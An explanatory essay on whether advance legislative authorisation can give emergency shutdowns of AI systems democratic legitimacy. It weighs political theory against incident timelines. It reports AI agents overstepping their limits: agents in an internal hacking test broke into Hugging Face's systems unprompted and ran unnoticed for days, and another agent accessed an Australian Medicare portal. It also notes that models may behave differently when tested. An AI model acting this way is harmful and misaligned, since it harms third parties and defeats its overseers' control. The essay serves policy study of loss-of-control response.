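# Democratic legitimacy and speed in AI emergencies, and how authorising action in advance is meant to reconcile them

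## What an AI emergency is, and where the time goes in responding to one

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes or threatens severe harm faster than ordinary lawmaking or regulation can respond. The system may be acting on its own, or a person may be using it against others. The harm develops in hours or days, while laws, votes and court review take weeks or years. Governments have faced this problem in epidemics, bank runs and wars, and most constitutions make some provision for it, but the provisions for AI are recent and few.

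An incident in July 2026 illustrates the difference. Over one weekend, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. (An agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out long tasks in many steps without a person directing each one.) California already had a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but it did not oblige OpenAI to report the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the first bill and signed a softer one the next year, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

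One kind of AI emergency is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is difficult or impossible. Definitions vary in strictness. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the wording of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control must be "extremely costly or impossible", to reserve the term for catastrophes. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, require only that human oversight fail to constrain an autonomous general-purpose system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The July breach arguably fits the RAND definition, since for more than a week nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing, but it does not fit the stricter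 one because OpenAI could switch the agents off once it looked.

### Authority, legitimacy and consent in advance

Somebody has to decide to stop such a system, and that decision raises two questions that are often confused. The first is whether the decider has authority, meaning the legal right to command. The second is whether the decision has democratic legitimacy, meaning a claim to be accepted because the people it binds authorised it, can see the reasons for it and can hold the decider to account. A decision can have either one without the other. A minister who stretches an old statute to shut down a service that millions of people use may win in court even though the public never agreed to such a step. Or a clear majority may want a dangerous model switched off when no official has the legal power to do it.

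The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), also separated two sources of legitimacy. A decision gets input legitimacy from the way citizens took part in making it, and output legitimacy from serving their welfare effectively. An official who acts within the hour, alone and on secret evidence, has little input legitimacy but may have a lot of output legitimacy if the danger was real. A legislature that debates for a month while the harm spreads has the opposite problem. Output legitimacy is hard to judge in an emergency, because the results are known only afterwards. Even then, a successful shutdown leaves no catastrophe as evidence that it was needed, so the public has to take that partly on trust.

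Pre-authorisation is meant to secure democratic input before an emergency begins. A legislature or other political body approves in advance that a named body may take specified measures if stated conditions are met. Once in law, this approval is a standing power, which an official can use without asking the legislature again. The condition that must be met first is called the trigger. The binding instruction that follows is an emergency order, which requires a company to restrict, slow, suspend or shut down an AI system. Similarly, firefighters may break down a door without asking a judge, because a legislature has already decided that a burning house is sufficient reason.

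The case for pre-authorisation is partly moral, and concerns whether consent to a type of action carries over to a particular action of that type. It is also partly about time, which some arithmetic helps to clarify.

### The four parts of a delay

The time between the start of a dangerous event and the moment when a measure against it takes effect has four parts:

total delay = detection + assessment + authorisation + execution

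Detection lasts until someone notices that something is wrong. Assessment lasts until someone who can act understands what the problem is, how bad it is and whose system is causing it. Authorisation lasts until someone with the legal right to order a measure does so, and execution lasts until the measure works.

Manuals on computer security usually leave authorisation out. Gruetzemacher lists detection, verification, response and recovery, closely matching the standard lifecycle from NIST, the US standards agency. That list suits a company dealing with its own machines, because the people who find the fault can generally shut them down. Authorisation needs to be listed as a separate step when the decision rests with a body that doesn't own the system.

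Pre-authorisation shortens only the time needed to authorise action. It does not help anyone notice an intrusion sooner, identify whose model is behind it, or shut down a cluster of servers faster. Laws that contain standing powers often include other measures that do help with those tasks, such as reporting duties, definitions of an incident, compulsory off-switches and drills. These measures may be more useful than the power itself, but they have their own costs, and a government could adopt them without giving any official the power to shut anything down.

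How much the saved time is worth depends on how the harm grows. Suppose it doubles every *d* days from a starting level H0. After a total delay of T days the harm is

H(T) = H0 × 2^(T/d)

In a hypothetical AI-driven attack, 10 organisations are compromised at the start and the count doubles every two days. Detection takes 3 days, assessment 2, authorisation 14 (because the legislature has to meet and pass something) and execution 1. After those 20 days, the count has doubled ten times, to 10,240. If an official had a standing power that cut authorisation to one day, the response would take 7 days and the count would reach about 113.

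If the same 20 days are instead split into 15 for detection, 3 for assessment, 1 for authorisation and 1 for execution, abolishing authorisation reduces the number of organisations harmed from 10,240 to about 7,240. That spares about 3,000 organisations but is far from a solution. In general, removing *a* days of authorisation divides the final harm by 2^(a/d), however long the other stages are. The remaining harm is H0 × 2^((T−a)/d), which depends on how long detection, assessment and execution take.

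The formula is only a rough approximation. No harm keeps doubling forever, and many never double. A data theft, for example, may be complete within an hour, after which responding quickly helps little. The formula fits best when something spreads, such as an attack that uses each compromised system to reach the next one.

Authorisation also takes longer for some measures than for others. Gruetzemacher's framework sorts measures by how much disruption they cause. Class 0 measures stay within roughly one datacentre, and a developer can often take them alone. Class 1 means shutting down computing clusters or cloud regions, or cutting parts of the network. Class 2 means an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as the power supply, which would harm perhaps billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. For an AI system that works against its overseers, Gruetzemacher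 proposes an escalation ladder on which each step needs approval at a higher political level and stays in place until officials have verified that the threat is gone. Class 2 would need the highest political authorisation and extremely high confidence in the evidence, and Gruetzemacher concedes that such confidence may not come quickly. Pre-authorisation addresses the delay in getting approval, but not the delay in gathering enough evidence.

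For accidents in which many AI systems interact faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher instead recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs that engineers install beforehand, like the rules that halt US share trading in a crash. Circuit-breakers are the most extreme form of pre-authorisation, because nobody decides anything during the emergency. Gruetzemacher thinks governments and companies could install them now with little political difficulty, whereas the escalation ladder would need legal groundwork on the scale of national security law.

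In either case, execution continues after containment is in place, because the danger returns if officials lift containment before anyone has removed the threat. This scheme is conceptual and has not been tested in a real catastrophe. It also excludes detection and verification from its scope, which the July breach suggests is a large omission.

### The Hugging Face breach by the calendar

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the core of the attack began on 8 July and that the attack peaked on 11–13 July, with activity leading up to it as early as May. The agents were taking part in an internal test of their hacking ability, and nobody had told them to attack another company. The attack was mild for an emergency. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials,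 but saw no sign of tampering with its public models. The case is useful because both companies published its dates in unusual detail.

Hugging Face responded quickly. It detected the intrusion itself and ended it two days later, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. It needed nobody's permission to remove an intruder from its own machines. Assessment went less smoothly. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company's own AI tools worked through a log of more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when people would usually need days. The company had first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the material. It had to switch to an open-weight model, which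 anybody can download and run. By 16 July the company had informed law enforcement and knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model was involved or whose it was.

OpenAI took much longer. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July one of its monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual account activity in its research systems, but OpenAI says nothing connected the alert with Hugging Face at that point. Investigators made the connection on 20 July, when they found evidence that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible and compared findings with Hugging Face. OpenAI blocked the test from running that day and publicly admitted its role on 21 July.

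| Part of the delay | What happened at OpenAI | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Core of the attack begins 8 July; first alert 19 July | 11 days |
| Assessment | Alert 19 July; evidence of a link to Hugging Face 20 July | 1 day |
| Authorisation | OpenAI decides to block the test, 20 July | Same day |
| Execution | Model family shut down by 23 July; one overlooked version on 29 July | 3 days, or 9 for the last version |

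Detection took up eleven of the fifteen days from 8 to 23 July. Forlini reports that OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Authorising the first measures took almost no time, because OpenAI was making decisions about its own property.

A standing power could have changed nothing before 16 July, because no official had anything to act on. From 16 to 20 July law enforcement knew of an attack by an AI system, but an emergency order would have required knowing whom to address it to. That would have been true even under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026) reported that two members of Congress put the bill forward within days of OpenAI's admission. A narrower power to make every large developer search its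 own records for contact with Hugging Face's systems, and answer within a day, might have done more in those four days. When the two companies compared notes on 20 July, one of OpenAI's internal addresses turned up in Hugging Face's investigation. A compulsory search on 16 July might have found the link sooner, although this is a guess, since the people searching would not yet have known what to look for.

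OpenAI found the evidence on 20 July but did not stop all training and use of the model until 25 July. It is unclear from the dates alone how much of those five days went on deciding and how much on carrying out the decision. An official with a standing shutdown power would have had a target once the evidence was found, and could have ordered a full stop that day. This is the only part of the timeline where such a power could plausibly have saved days, but the attack on Hugging Face had already been over for a week by 20 July.

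Authorisation took little of the time in July 2026 because OpenAI, which owned the agents, wanted to stop them. If OpenAI had disputed the evidence, or judged the test too valuable to interrupt, somebody else would have had to compel it, and without an existing legal power that could have taken months. A standing power is meant for cases where a company refuses to cooperate, so the events of July 2026 did not test one.

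### Telling the government

The response to an Australian case from the same summer was slower, and the delay came at a different stage. An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI became aware of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Depending on when in August OpenAI found out, between 44 and 74 days passed before the company knew, and between 10 and 40 more before the government did. For the government, all 84 days count as detection time, so even an excellent emergency statute would have gone unused until 10 September.

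Reporting duties are meant to shorten the second of those gaps, between when a company learns of an incident and when a government does. Under California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The office must review the reports and may pass them on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but that section of the law gives it no power to order anything. The section also exempts the reports from public records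 requests, and the public gets only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. This is a weakness for democratic legitimacy, because citizens cannot hold anyone to account for incidents they never hear about.

None of this applied in July, because the duty to report covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED notes that it expressly excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to Mission Local, an official of the Office of Emergency Services confirmed at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI says that it contacted law enforcement and other authorities anyway, and it has since asked for a stricter statute, according to The Next Web's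 *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California does have one way to learn about risks inside the companies before anything goes wrong. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* sets out. A quarterly summary can alert officials to a type of danger, but it doesn't help them respond to an attack that lasts a weekend.

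Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, had already proposed a stricter design. Developers would notify a government agency immediately, and at the latest 24 hours after discovering an incident, through a telephone line or mailbox monitored around the clock. The agency would then coordinate containment if needed. Ortega presents the 24-hour limit as a compromise, because companies need some time to work out what has happened and consult experts, but the agency may need to know at once to limit the damage. Other dangerous industries in the United States already have similar limits. Airlines must notify accident investigators immediately, laboratories have 24 hours to report the escape of a genetically engineered organism, and nuclear plants have between 1 and 24 hours, depending on severity.

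Ortega's more original idea is to assess events against a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that a frontier model poses no unacceptable danger. The developer would write the case before releasing the model, and any event that weakens one of its claims would count as an incident. If the developer has claimed that its model cannot help an amateur attack the power grid, and then finds an amateur using it for that, nobody needs to debate whether the event is serious enough to report, because the company did most of the thinking beforehand. Ortega anticipates the objection that companies would learn to claim as little as possible, and suggests letting the agency review each case before the model's release and insist on broad claims, for example that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

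The proposal covers only models that the public can already use. The July agents were running an internal test, and one of the models behind them was an unreleased prototype, so this scheme would not have covered the breach either, though for a different reason from California's. If a 24-hour duty had applied, counting from 20 July, the government would have heard by 21 July, the day OpenAI made the breach public. Under a 15-day rule, the deadline would have been 4 August. Neither limit would have shortened the eleven days before OpenAI noticed the breach, because both run from discovery. In the Medicare case, a 24-hour limit would have informed the government at least nine days sooner, and perhaps more than a month sooner. A 15-day limit might have made no difference, because if OpenAI learned of the access at the end of August, its notice on 10 September was already within the limit.

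Ortega also collects figures on how fast governments have acted once they knew of an emergency. US aviation authorities closed the national airspace within an hour of the first aircraft hitting the World Trade Center in 2001. Soviet authorities evacuated the town nearest to Chernobyl after 36 hours, and the governor of Pennsylvania announced a partial evacuation around Three Mile Island after about 56 hours. Singapore began to quarantine people within a month of its first recorded SARS case in 2003. The cases are too different to rank, but the fastest response came where the danger was on television and the agency already controlled what it had to shut down.

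### What governments lacked

Before the breach, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) had examined three hypothetical emergencies in *AI Emergency Preparedness*: an AI system escapes control, foreign actors steal a powerful model, and a public model helps people make biological weapons. They asked what the US government would know at each step and who would act. They divided the work into detection, escalation and response, and found gaps in all three.

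On detection, the rules at the time came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Developers had to share the results of safety tests, but they had no duty to report a dangerous ability that engineers noticed during development, outside any formal test. On escalation, Wasil and colleagues imagined a junior official who receives an alarming report and does not know whom to pass it to, or who passes it to a superior without the background to see why it matters. Both failures belong under assessment in the four-part split, and giving officials more power would not fix them. On response, Wasil and colleagues warned that the government might have only days or weeks to act, with few plans and no clear division of labour between agencies. In their loss-of-control scenario, officials ought to halt the model's development, secure it against theft and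 convene experts, all within 48 hours. This would require a legal power to halt a private company's research, which pre-authorisation would supply.

Their remedies included staffed hotlines, regular interviews with developers' employees, government inspectors inside the companies, emergency drills, and written triggers for activating a plan. Hotlines and interviews only work if somebody in the company has noticed the danger, and it seems that nobody at OpenAI had for eleven days in July 2026. Inspectors with access to the company's monitoring data would have had a better chance of noticing it, though they would have been looking at the same alerts that OpenAI's staff missed.

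A year after Wasil and colleagues, Somani and colleagues at RAND reported similar findings on loss of control. Governments and companies had no common framework for analysing the risk and did not agree on which warning signs to watch for. Detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it, in which case even a quickly approved order would come too late.

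Their most damaging finding for pre-authorisation was that no clear thresholds existed for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. A legislature can grant a power in advance without settling that question, and will still appear prepared. In an emergency, officials would no longer need the legislature's permission, but they would spend the same hours debating whether this was the kind of event the legislature had in mind.

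## Why consent given in advance might justify a fast decision, and where the argument fails

When officials argue about whether an event is the kind the legislature had in mind, they are arguing about what the legislature agreed to. The case for pre-authorisation rests on the idea that agreement to a type of action, given calmly and in advance, also covers a particular action of that type which someone takes later in a hurry. The argument has four steps:

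1. A decision is legitimate if the people it binds authorised it through a fair procedure, such as a vote in an elected legislature.
2. The legislature can complete that procedure before an emergency begins.
3. An act that stays within the terms of the resulting rule inherits the rule's authority.
4. An official who acts within the rule therefore needs no further consent at the moment of action.

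Most government action already relies on consent given in advance. Nobody votes on each arrest or tax demand, and few people think the police or the tax office lack consent for that reason. In an emergency, the argument has to justify more, because the official has little evidence, the order may affect millions of people, and objections come too late to stop it.

Even if all four steps hold, the argument establishes only authorisation, which is one part of democratic legitimacy alongside visible reasons and accountability. A vote this year can authorise an order in three years' time, but nobody can give the reasons for that order until the danger appears. The official therefore still owes the public an explanation afterwards.

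### Consent that ages

The second step assumes that legislators understand what they are agreeing to. Suppose that, while few people depend on frontier models, a legislature gives a minister the power to shut any of them down. Five years later, hospitals use such a model to plan operations. The legislators accepted some risk of a mistaken shutdown, but at a time when one would have done much less harm. Or they may have underestimated the danger from these models and attached conditions that now make the power too slow to use.

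The US central bank has acted on consent given decades earlier. In 1932 Congress allowed the Federal Reserve to lend beyond its usual borrowers in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and in March 2008 the Fed used that power to help rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns. Paul Volcker, a former Fed chairman, said it had gone to "the very edge of its lawful and implied powers", a remark quoted in Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*. Nobody could ask the legislators of 1932 whether they had meant to allow such a rescue. Congress responded in 2010 by barring the Fed from using the power to rescue a single failing company.

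A later public may also disagree with an earlier one. That is true of every old statute, but people who dislike an ordinary law can see it at work and campaign for repeal before its next use. An emergency power may go unused for decades and then do all its damage in a week. The lack of a repeal is poor evidence of agreement, since most voters will never have heard of the power. A sunset clause, which ends the power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, at least ensures that somebody reconsiders it. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposes requiring a larger majority for each successive extension of an emergency.

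### Specific rules and vague ones

The third step, that an act within the rule takes its authority from the rule, creates a dilemma about how specific the rule should be. If it is specific, everyone can know what they have agreed to, but it will not cover events that nobody foresaw. Making it vague enough to cover such events leaves the official free to do almost anything.

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, an article on emergencies and the US constitution, recounts a case in which a president's order went beyond what Congress had authorised. During hostilities with France at the end of the eighteenth century, Congress let the president order the navy to seize ships sailing *to* French ports. President John Adams's order also covered ships sailing *from* them. Captain George Little followed the order and seized the *Flying Fish*, a Danish-flagged ship coming from a French port. In 1804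 the Supreme Court made him pay damages, because a presidential order could not legalise what Congress had not allowed. California's reporting duty had a similar gap in July 2026, when it did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 shows the opposite danger. Its Article 48 let the president take "necessary measures" if public security and order were seriously endangered. Parliament never passed the statute that the constitution called for to settle the details. In February 1933, the day after a fire at the parliament building, President Hindenburg used the article at Hitler's request to suspend civil liberties, and the decree stayed in force until 1945. Formally, Hindenburg acted on a power that an elected assembly had approved fourteen years earlier. More recent American disputes over words such as "invasion" and "emergency" raise the same worry, and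 an article in The Dispatch warns that such words become "blank checks" if courts read them loosely.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, thought that this dilemma had no solution. As Criddle (2010) summarises his view in *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, nobody can anticipate the precise details of an emergency, so the law cannot constrain the person who deals with it. That person, the sovereign, must be free to decide whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. Schmitt would reject pre-authorisation as a pretence, because the official would act even without a statute and would ignore or stretch one that didn't fit the event.

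Schmitt's premise is partly true, but he concludes more from it than it supports. *Emergency, Democracy, and Public Discourse* points out that many emergencies are foreseeable, since hurricanes come every year and governments should have expected even the COVID-19 pandemic. Two years before the July breach, Wasil and colleagues were writing about an AI system escaping control. They didn't foresee the details, but a legislature could have used their scenario to decide who would be in charge and what that person must not do.

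Holmes (2009), in *In Case of Emergency*, offers a stronger answer to the dilemma, beginning with an episode in a hospital.

 

Holmes's daughter lay in a coma after a fall, and two nurses hurried in to give her blood. First, one read out the blood type on the bag and the other read out the type on the chart, then they swapped and repeated the check. They followed this script even though seconds mattered, because people under pressure make fatal mistakes. Holmes concludes that urgency is a reason to follow rules written beforehand, since nobody has time to think.

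Defenders of executive discretion after 2001 argued that terrorism was too new for old rules. Holmes replies that they confused urgency with novelty. A house fire is urgent but familiar, so firefighters can drill for it. Nuclear terrorism was new, but the threat would last for decades, which left time for consultation. Familiar emergencies call for first-order rules, which tell people what to do, such as "always wash your hands". New threats call for second-order rules, which tell people how to decide, such as getting a second opinion before major surgery. Even if a legislature cannot list every case in which the government may detain someone without charge, it can prescribe the procedure for deciding.

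A legislature could treat AI in the same way. It cannot describe every dangerous thing a model might do, but it can require an outside technical team to confirm whose system is responsible, and the official to write down the evidence and consider a milder measure first. But an AI emergency may be both urgent and new. The July attack came from an unfamiliar kind of intruder and peaked over three days, which leaves little time for second opinions. Some second-order rules are quick, as the nurses' check was, but a quick check mostly catches crude mistakes, such as sending the order to the wrong company, and is less likely to reveal that the whole theory of the danger is wrong.

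### Rome's six months

In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter built a theory of emergency government largely on second-order rules. His oldest model was the Roman Republic. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the consuls, the two chief magistrates, to name a dictator, who held sweeping powers for at most six months. Rossiter drew up a list of conditions based on Rome and on modern democracies at war. The people who will hold emergency powers must not decide whether the emergency has begun or when it has ended. The government must plan at the outset for the arrangement to end, and no measure may go further than the crisis needs or outlast it.

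Rossiter would accept pre-authorisation on those terms. A statute that let one minister both declare the trigger met and issue the emergency order would fail his test, but it might pass if a separate body had to decide whether the trigger had been met. This would add to the delay, though perhaps only by an hour or two if the body were small and always on call.

But such limits have failed when the person holding the power wanted to escape them. Sulla and Julius Caesar both took the Roman dictatorship without the six-month limit, and Caesar eventually took it for life. Weimar's parliament had the right to cancel measures under Article 48, but when it did so in July 1930, the president dissolved parliament. Rossiter knew this history, and could point to Britain, which fought the Second World War under very broad emergency statutes and then held a free election in 1945 that the wartime prime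 minister lost. His conditions seem to work as a warning system in countries where politicians already respect them, because they give the public a definite date or a missing signature to object to.

### Acting without a rule

In his *Second Treatise of Government*, published around 1690, John Locke defined prerogative as the power to act at discretion for the public good, without the law's direction "and sometimes even against it". He treated this power as the starting point and the rules as something people add later. Locke thought rulers needed it because a legislature is too large to act quickly and no law can foresee everything. His example is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading.

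For Locke, this power comes from the people, who tacitly permit it as long as the ruler uses it for their good. If the ruler abuses it, they may limit it by law without taking away anything that was rightfully the ruler's. Locke would therefore accept a statute specifying when an official may shut down an AI system, but he would still allow the official to act in a case the statute failed to foresee. In his view, then, pre-authorisation can never cover every use of emergency power.

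The argument is weakest on how to remedy a wrong decision. Locke judges a use of prerogative by whether it helps or hurts the people, which is close to what Scharpf called output legitimacy. When the ruler and the people disagree about that, Locke finds "no judge on earth" between them, and the people can only appeal to heaven, meaning revolt. Revolt doesn't help the customers of a service that an official wrongly shut down for a week. Locke also noticed that good rulers can be the most dangerous to liberty, because bad successors cite what they did as precedent. A government could later cite the justified shutdown of a dangerous model as precedent for shutting down one that embarrassed it.

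Gross keeps Locke's idea that officials may have to break the law, but moves the consent from before the act to after it. Under his Extra-Legal Measures model, an official facing a grave danger acts illegally, admits it openly and leaves the public to judge. The public may approve, directly or through its representatives, or it may demand the official's resignation, prosecution or payment of damages. In one of Gross's examples, the Supreme Court ruled against Captain Little, and Congress later repaid what he had lost. A court fined General Andrew Jackson $1,000 after he jailed a judge in New Orleans in 1815, and he waited 29 years for his refund. Gross wants this uncertainty because an official who risks punishment will break the law only when the need is great.

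In Gross's terms, Locke relies on consent that is implicit, general and given beforehand, whereas Gross's own model requires consent that is explicit, particular and given afterwards. Pre-authorisation provides consent that is explicit, but general and given beforehand. People can then no longer object that nobody agreed to anything, but they can still object that nobody agreed to the particular order.

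Gross would mostly reject pre-authorisation, because he thinks emergency measures written into law outlast the emergency and spread into ordinary government. His main example is torture to find a hidden bomb. He would rather keep an absolute ban that an officer breaks at her own risk than have judges issue torture warrants. But Gross limits his article to violent crises, and the argument is weaker for AI. Suspending a computer service may be costly and unjust, but society has no absolute taboo against it that a statute would destroy.

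A more practical objection is that an official who wants to stop a frontier model usually needs the company's engineers to do it, and a company can refuse an order that the official admits is illegal. The officials in Gross's examples mostly acted themselves or commanded the people who did. Gross's approach is also slow if officials hesitate, as Gross intends them to. In the earlier example where harm doubles every two days, a minister who spends four days worrying about prosecution lets the harm grow fourfold.

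### Trusting the executive

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, expect much less from legal limits of any kind. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, they compare the US response to the attacks of September 2001 with the response to the financial crisis of 2008. In both cases Congress gave the executive large new powers, and they find that politics shaped the result, rather than the constitution or statutes. They explain this pattern using Schmitt's ideas. In their book *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they also argue that judges and legislators should defer strongly to the government during an emergency.

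The usual reply is that deference does lasting harm. *Accommodating Emergencies*, an earlier paper by the same two scholars, disputes the two common versions of this argument. The ratchet theory holds that governments gain powers in each crisis and never give all of them back. The panic theory holds that frightened people support unwise policies and need the law to restrain them.

Posner and Vermeule would presumably welcome a broad standing power over AI and expect little from a carefully worded trigger. They might also think pre-authorisation unnecessary, since a frightened Congress would soon grant the power anyway. According to The New Rambler's *Review of TO THE EDGE*, they would give up legal constraints on leaders but keep the public's ability to vote on those leaders.

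But voters can only punish what they know about, and much of the evidence in an AI emergency will be secret or technical. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, proposes that courts stop deferring and examine the facts when there is reason to believe that officials lied about an emergency or grossly exaggerated it. Holmes adds that secrecy and speed are more useful for carrying out a policy than for deciding on one, and blames some of the worst mistakes between 2001 and 2008 on an unchecked presidency. Posner and Vermeule are probably right that Congress will grant power in a crisis, but it may not be able to do so within days, and in an AI emergency power granted later may be useless.

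### Deliberating early

In an interview with David Johnson of *Boston Review* about her book *Thinking in an Emergency*, the literary scholar and social theorist Elaine Scarry argues that governments use the claim of emergency to persuade people to give up governing themselves. She argues that people can instead act fast without abandoning democracy if they deliberate about a procedure beforehand, build the results into it and practise it. Practice also leaves room for judgment, because people who have rehearsed nine of the ten things they must do have only one to invent on the spot.

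Scarry's examples involve whole populations. Communities in Saskatchewan made contracts to help one another in a disaster. Swiss law obliges citizens to build a fallout shelter at home or pay for a place in a public one, and about 80 percent of voters backed the law in a 2003 referendum. The United States, by contrast, spent billions on shelters for its leaders without asking the public, and Scarry says that Congress did not even know that one was being built for it.

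Scarry's account also partly eases the dilemma between specific and vague rules. When an earthquake struck the Japanese city of Kobe in 1995, members of neighbourhood associations came to help clear the rubble. They had swept streets and looked after children and the elderly together, but had never drilled for an earthquake. She thinks this habit of shared responsibility carried over to an event no rule had described.

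Scarry would accept pre-authorisation if the public took part in writing the procedure and practised it. According to a review in The Christian Century, the arrangements she admires allow some restrictions on rights for very short periods, under lines of authority settled beforehand. She would find little to value in a statute that a committee passed unnoticed and that gave one official a power nobody ever rehearses.

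Kahn replies in *Democracy Won't Help* that no court can make people deliberate, and that eighteenth-century models are unlikely to solve present-day problems. The objection is stronger for AI, because ordinary citizens who could carry their neighbours up a staircase cannot shut down a model in a datacentre. Drills for an AI emergency would mostly involve officials and company engineers, with the public represented by legislators at best. The public would take less part than Scarry describes, although an exercise with a published report would at least show voters what powers they had agreed to before anyone used them.

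### Four ways to commit in advance

People who call for preparation often mean different things by it. An April 2026 column in The Progressive calls for both legislation "on the shelf, ready to pass" when a crisis comes and legal authority, established in advance, to shut down a dangerous system. Only the first requires a vote during the emergency. Advance commitment takes at least four forms, which differ greatly in how much consent they involve.

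A **standing delegation** lets a named official decide whether the conditions are met. The legislature has consented to a type of action and to that official's judgment, so its consent is real but general. The Fed's 1932 power was one such delegation. Chatham House, a London think tank, has proposed emergency powers that pre-defined triggers would activate.

An **automatic rule**, such as a circuit-breaker, leaves nothing to decide during the emergency. If a legislature writes the rule, it consents to the particular act, because it has agreed that this measure will follow whenever this condition occurs. But nobody can withhold the measure if the condition occurs for a harmless reason, and the rule does not trigger if the danger takes another form.

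A drafted bill has no public consent until the legislature passes it. The 2008 bank rescue, known as TARP, is sometimes cited as a success for preparation. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a Substack essay by gabsherm on how advocates could shape AI law after a crisis, traces TARP's terms to a proposal of about three pages that the Treasury is said to have drafted months earlier. The proposal set the terms of the negotiation but gave the Treasury no authority to spend. The Treasury sent its text to Congress on 20 September 2008. The House of Representatives rejected a revised bill by 228 to 205 on 29 September and passed another version on 3 October.

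Thirteen days was fast for a legislature, but in the example where harm doubles every two days, harm would grow about ninetyfold in that time. Congress also used the time to change the bill. The Treasury's draft would have barred courts from reviewing the department's decisions, while the final act allowed some review, created a special inspector general and released the $700 billion in stages. If officials had treated the draft as an authorisation, they would have acted on terms that Congress was about to reject.

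Other drafts have waited longer to become law. A US commission on cyber security published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020, but the reporting law that drew on them passed only in 2022, as gabsherm notes. Drafting a law in advance saves writing time, but legislators still need time to agree on it.

Congress's vote did not settle how the money would be used. It had approved a fund for buying troubled assets from financial institutions, but the Treasury soon used the money to buy shares in banks. In December 2008 President Bush drew on the same fund for loans to General Motors and Chrysler, about a week after a separate bill to help the carmakers had failed in the Senate. The law's wording arguably allowed the loans, but probably few legislators thought in October that they were voting to rescue carmakers.

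An **obligation accepted by contract** binds a company because the company agreed to it. A government could, for example, buy AI services only from developers that promise to suspend a model within an hour of a request. The company's consent is unusually strong, since it is explicit and comes from the party that must obey. But other customers who lose the service never agreed to the arrangement, and voters may not know it exists. If the company breaks its promise, the usual remedy is compensation, which a court may award long after the model has done its harm.

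## Acting on powers written for other purposes: the June 2026 order against two Claude models

A government that has made no such commitment for AI still holds older standing powers, and in a hurry it may stretch one to cover AI. The US Commerce Department did this on 12 June 2026, a month before the breach at Hugging Face. It used export control law, which restricts foreign access to sensitive goods and know-how, to bar foreign nationals from two models made by the American company Anthropic. Within hours, Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. National Law Review describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

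Officials had no AI law to use instead. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an essay critical of the order, points out that ten days before the order the White House had chosen a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release and had disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

### Four laws within reach

Two years before the order, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, had looked for powers that might fill this gap. Its memorandum *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* examines US statutes that could help the government track and license frontier models without new legislation. LawAI concluded that these statutes together would not provide a full licensing regime. Four of them could matter in an emergency.

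The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS normally restricts an item by publishing a rule, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a particular kind of transaction. In August 2022 it sent the chipmaker Nvidia such a letter about sales of certain chips to China and Russia. The export rules thus contain a standing power that can be used at emergency speed. This power suits chips, which have to cross a border to reach a foreign buyer, better than frontier models, which usually stay on the company's servers while customers send them questions over the internet.

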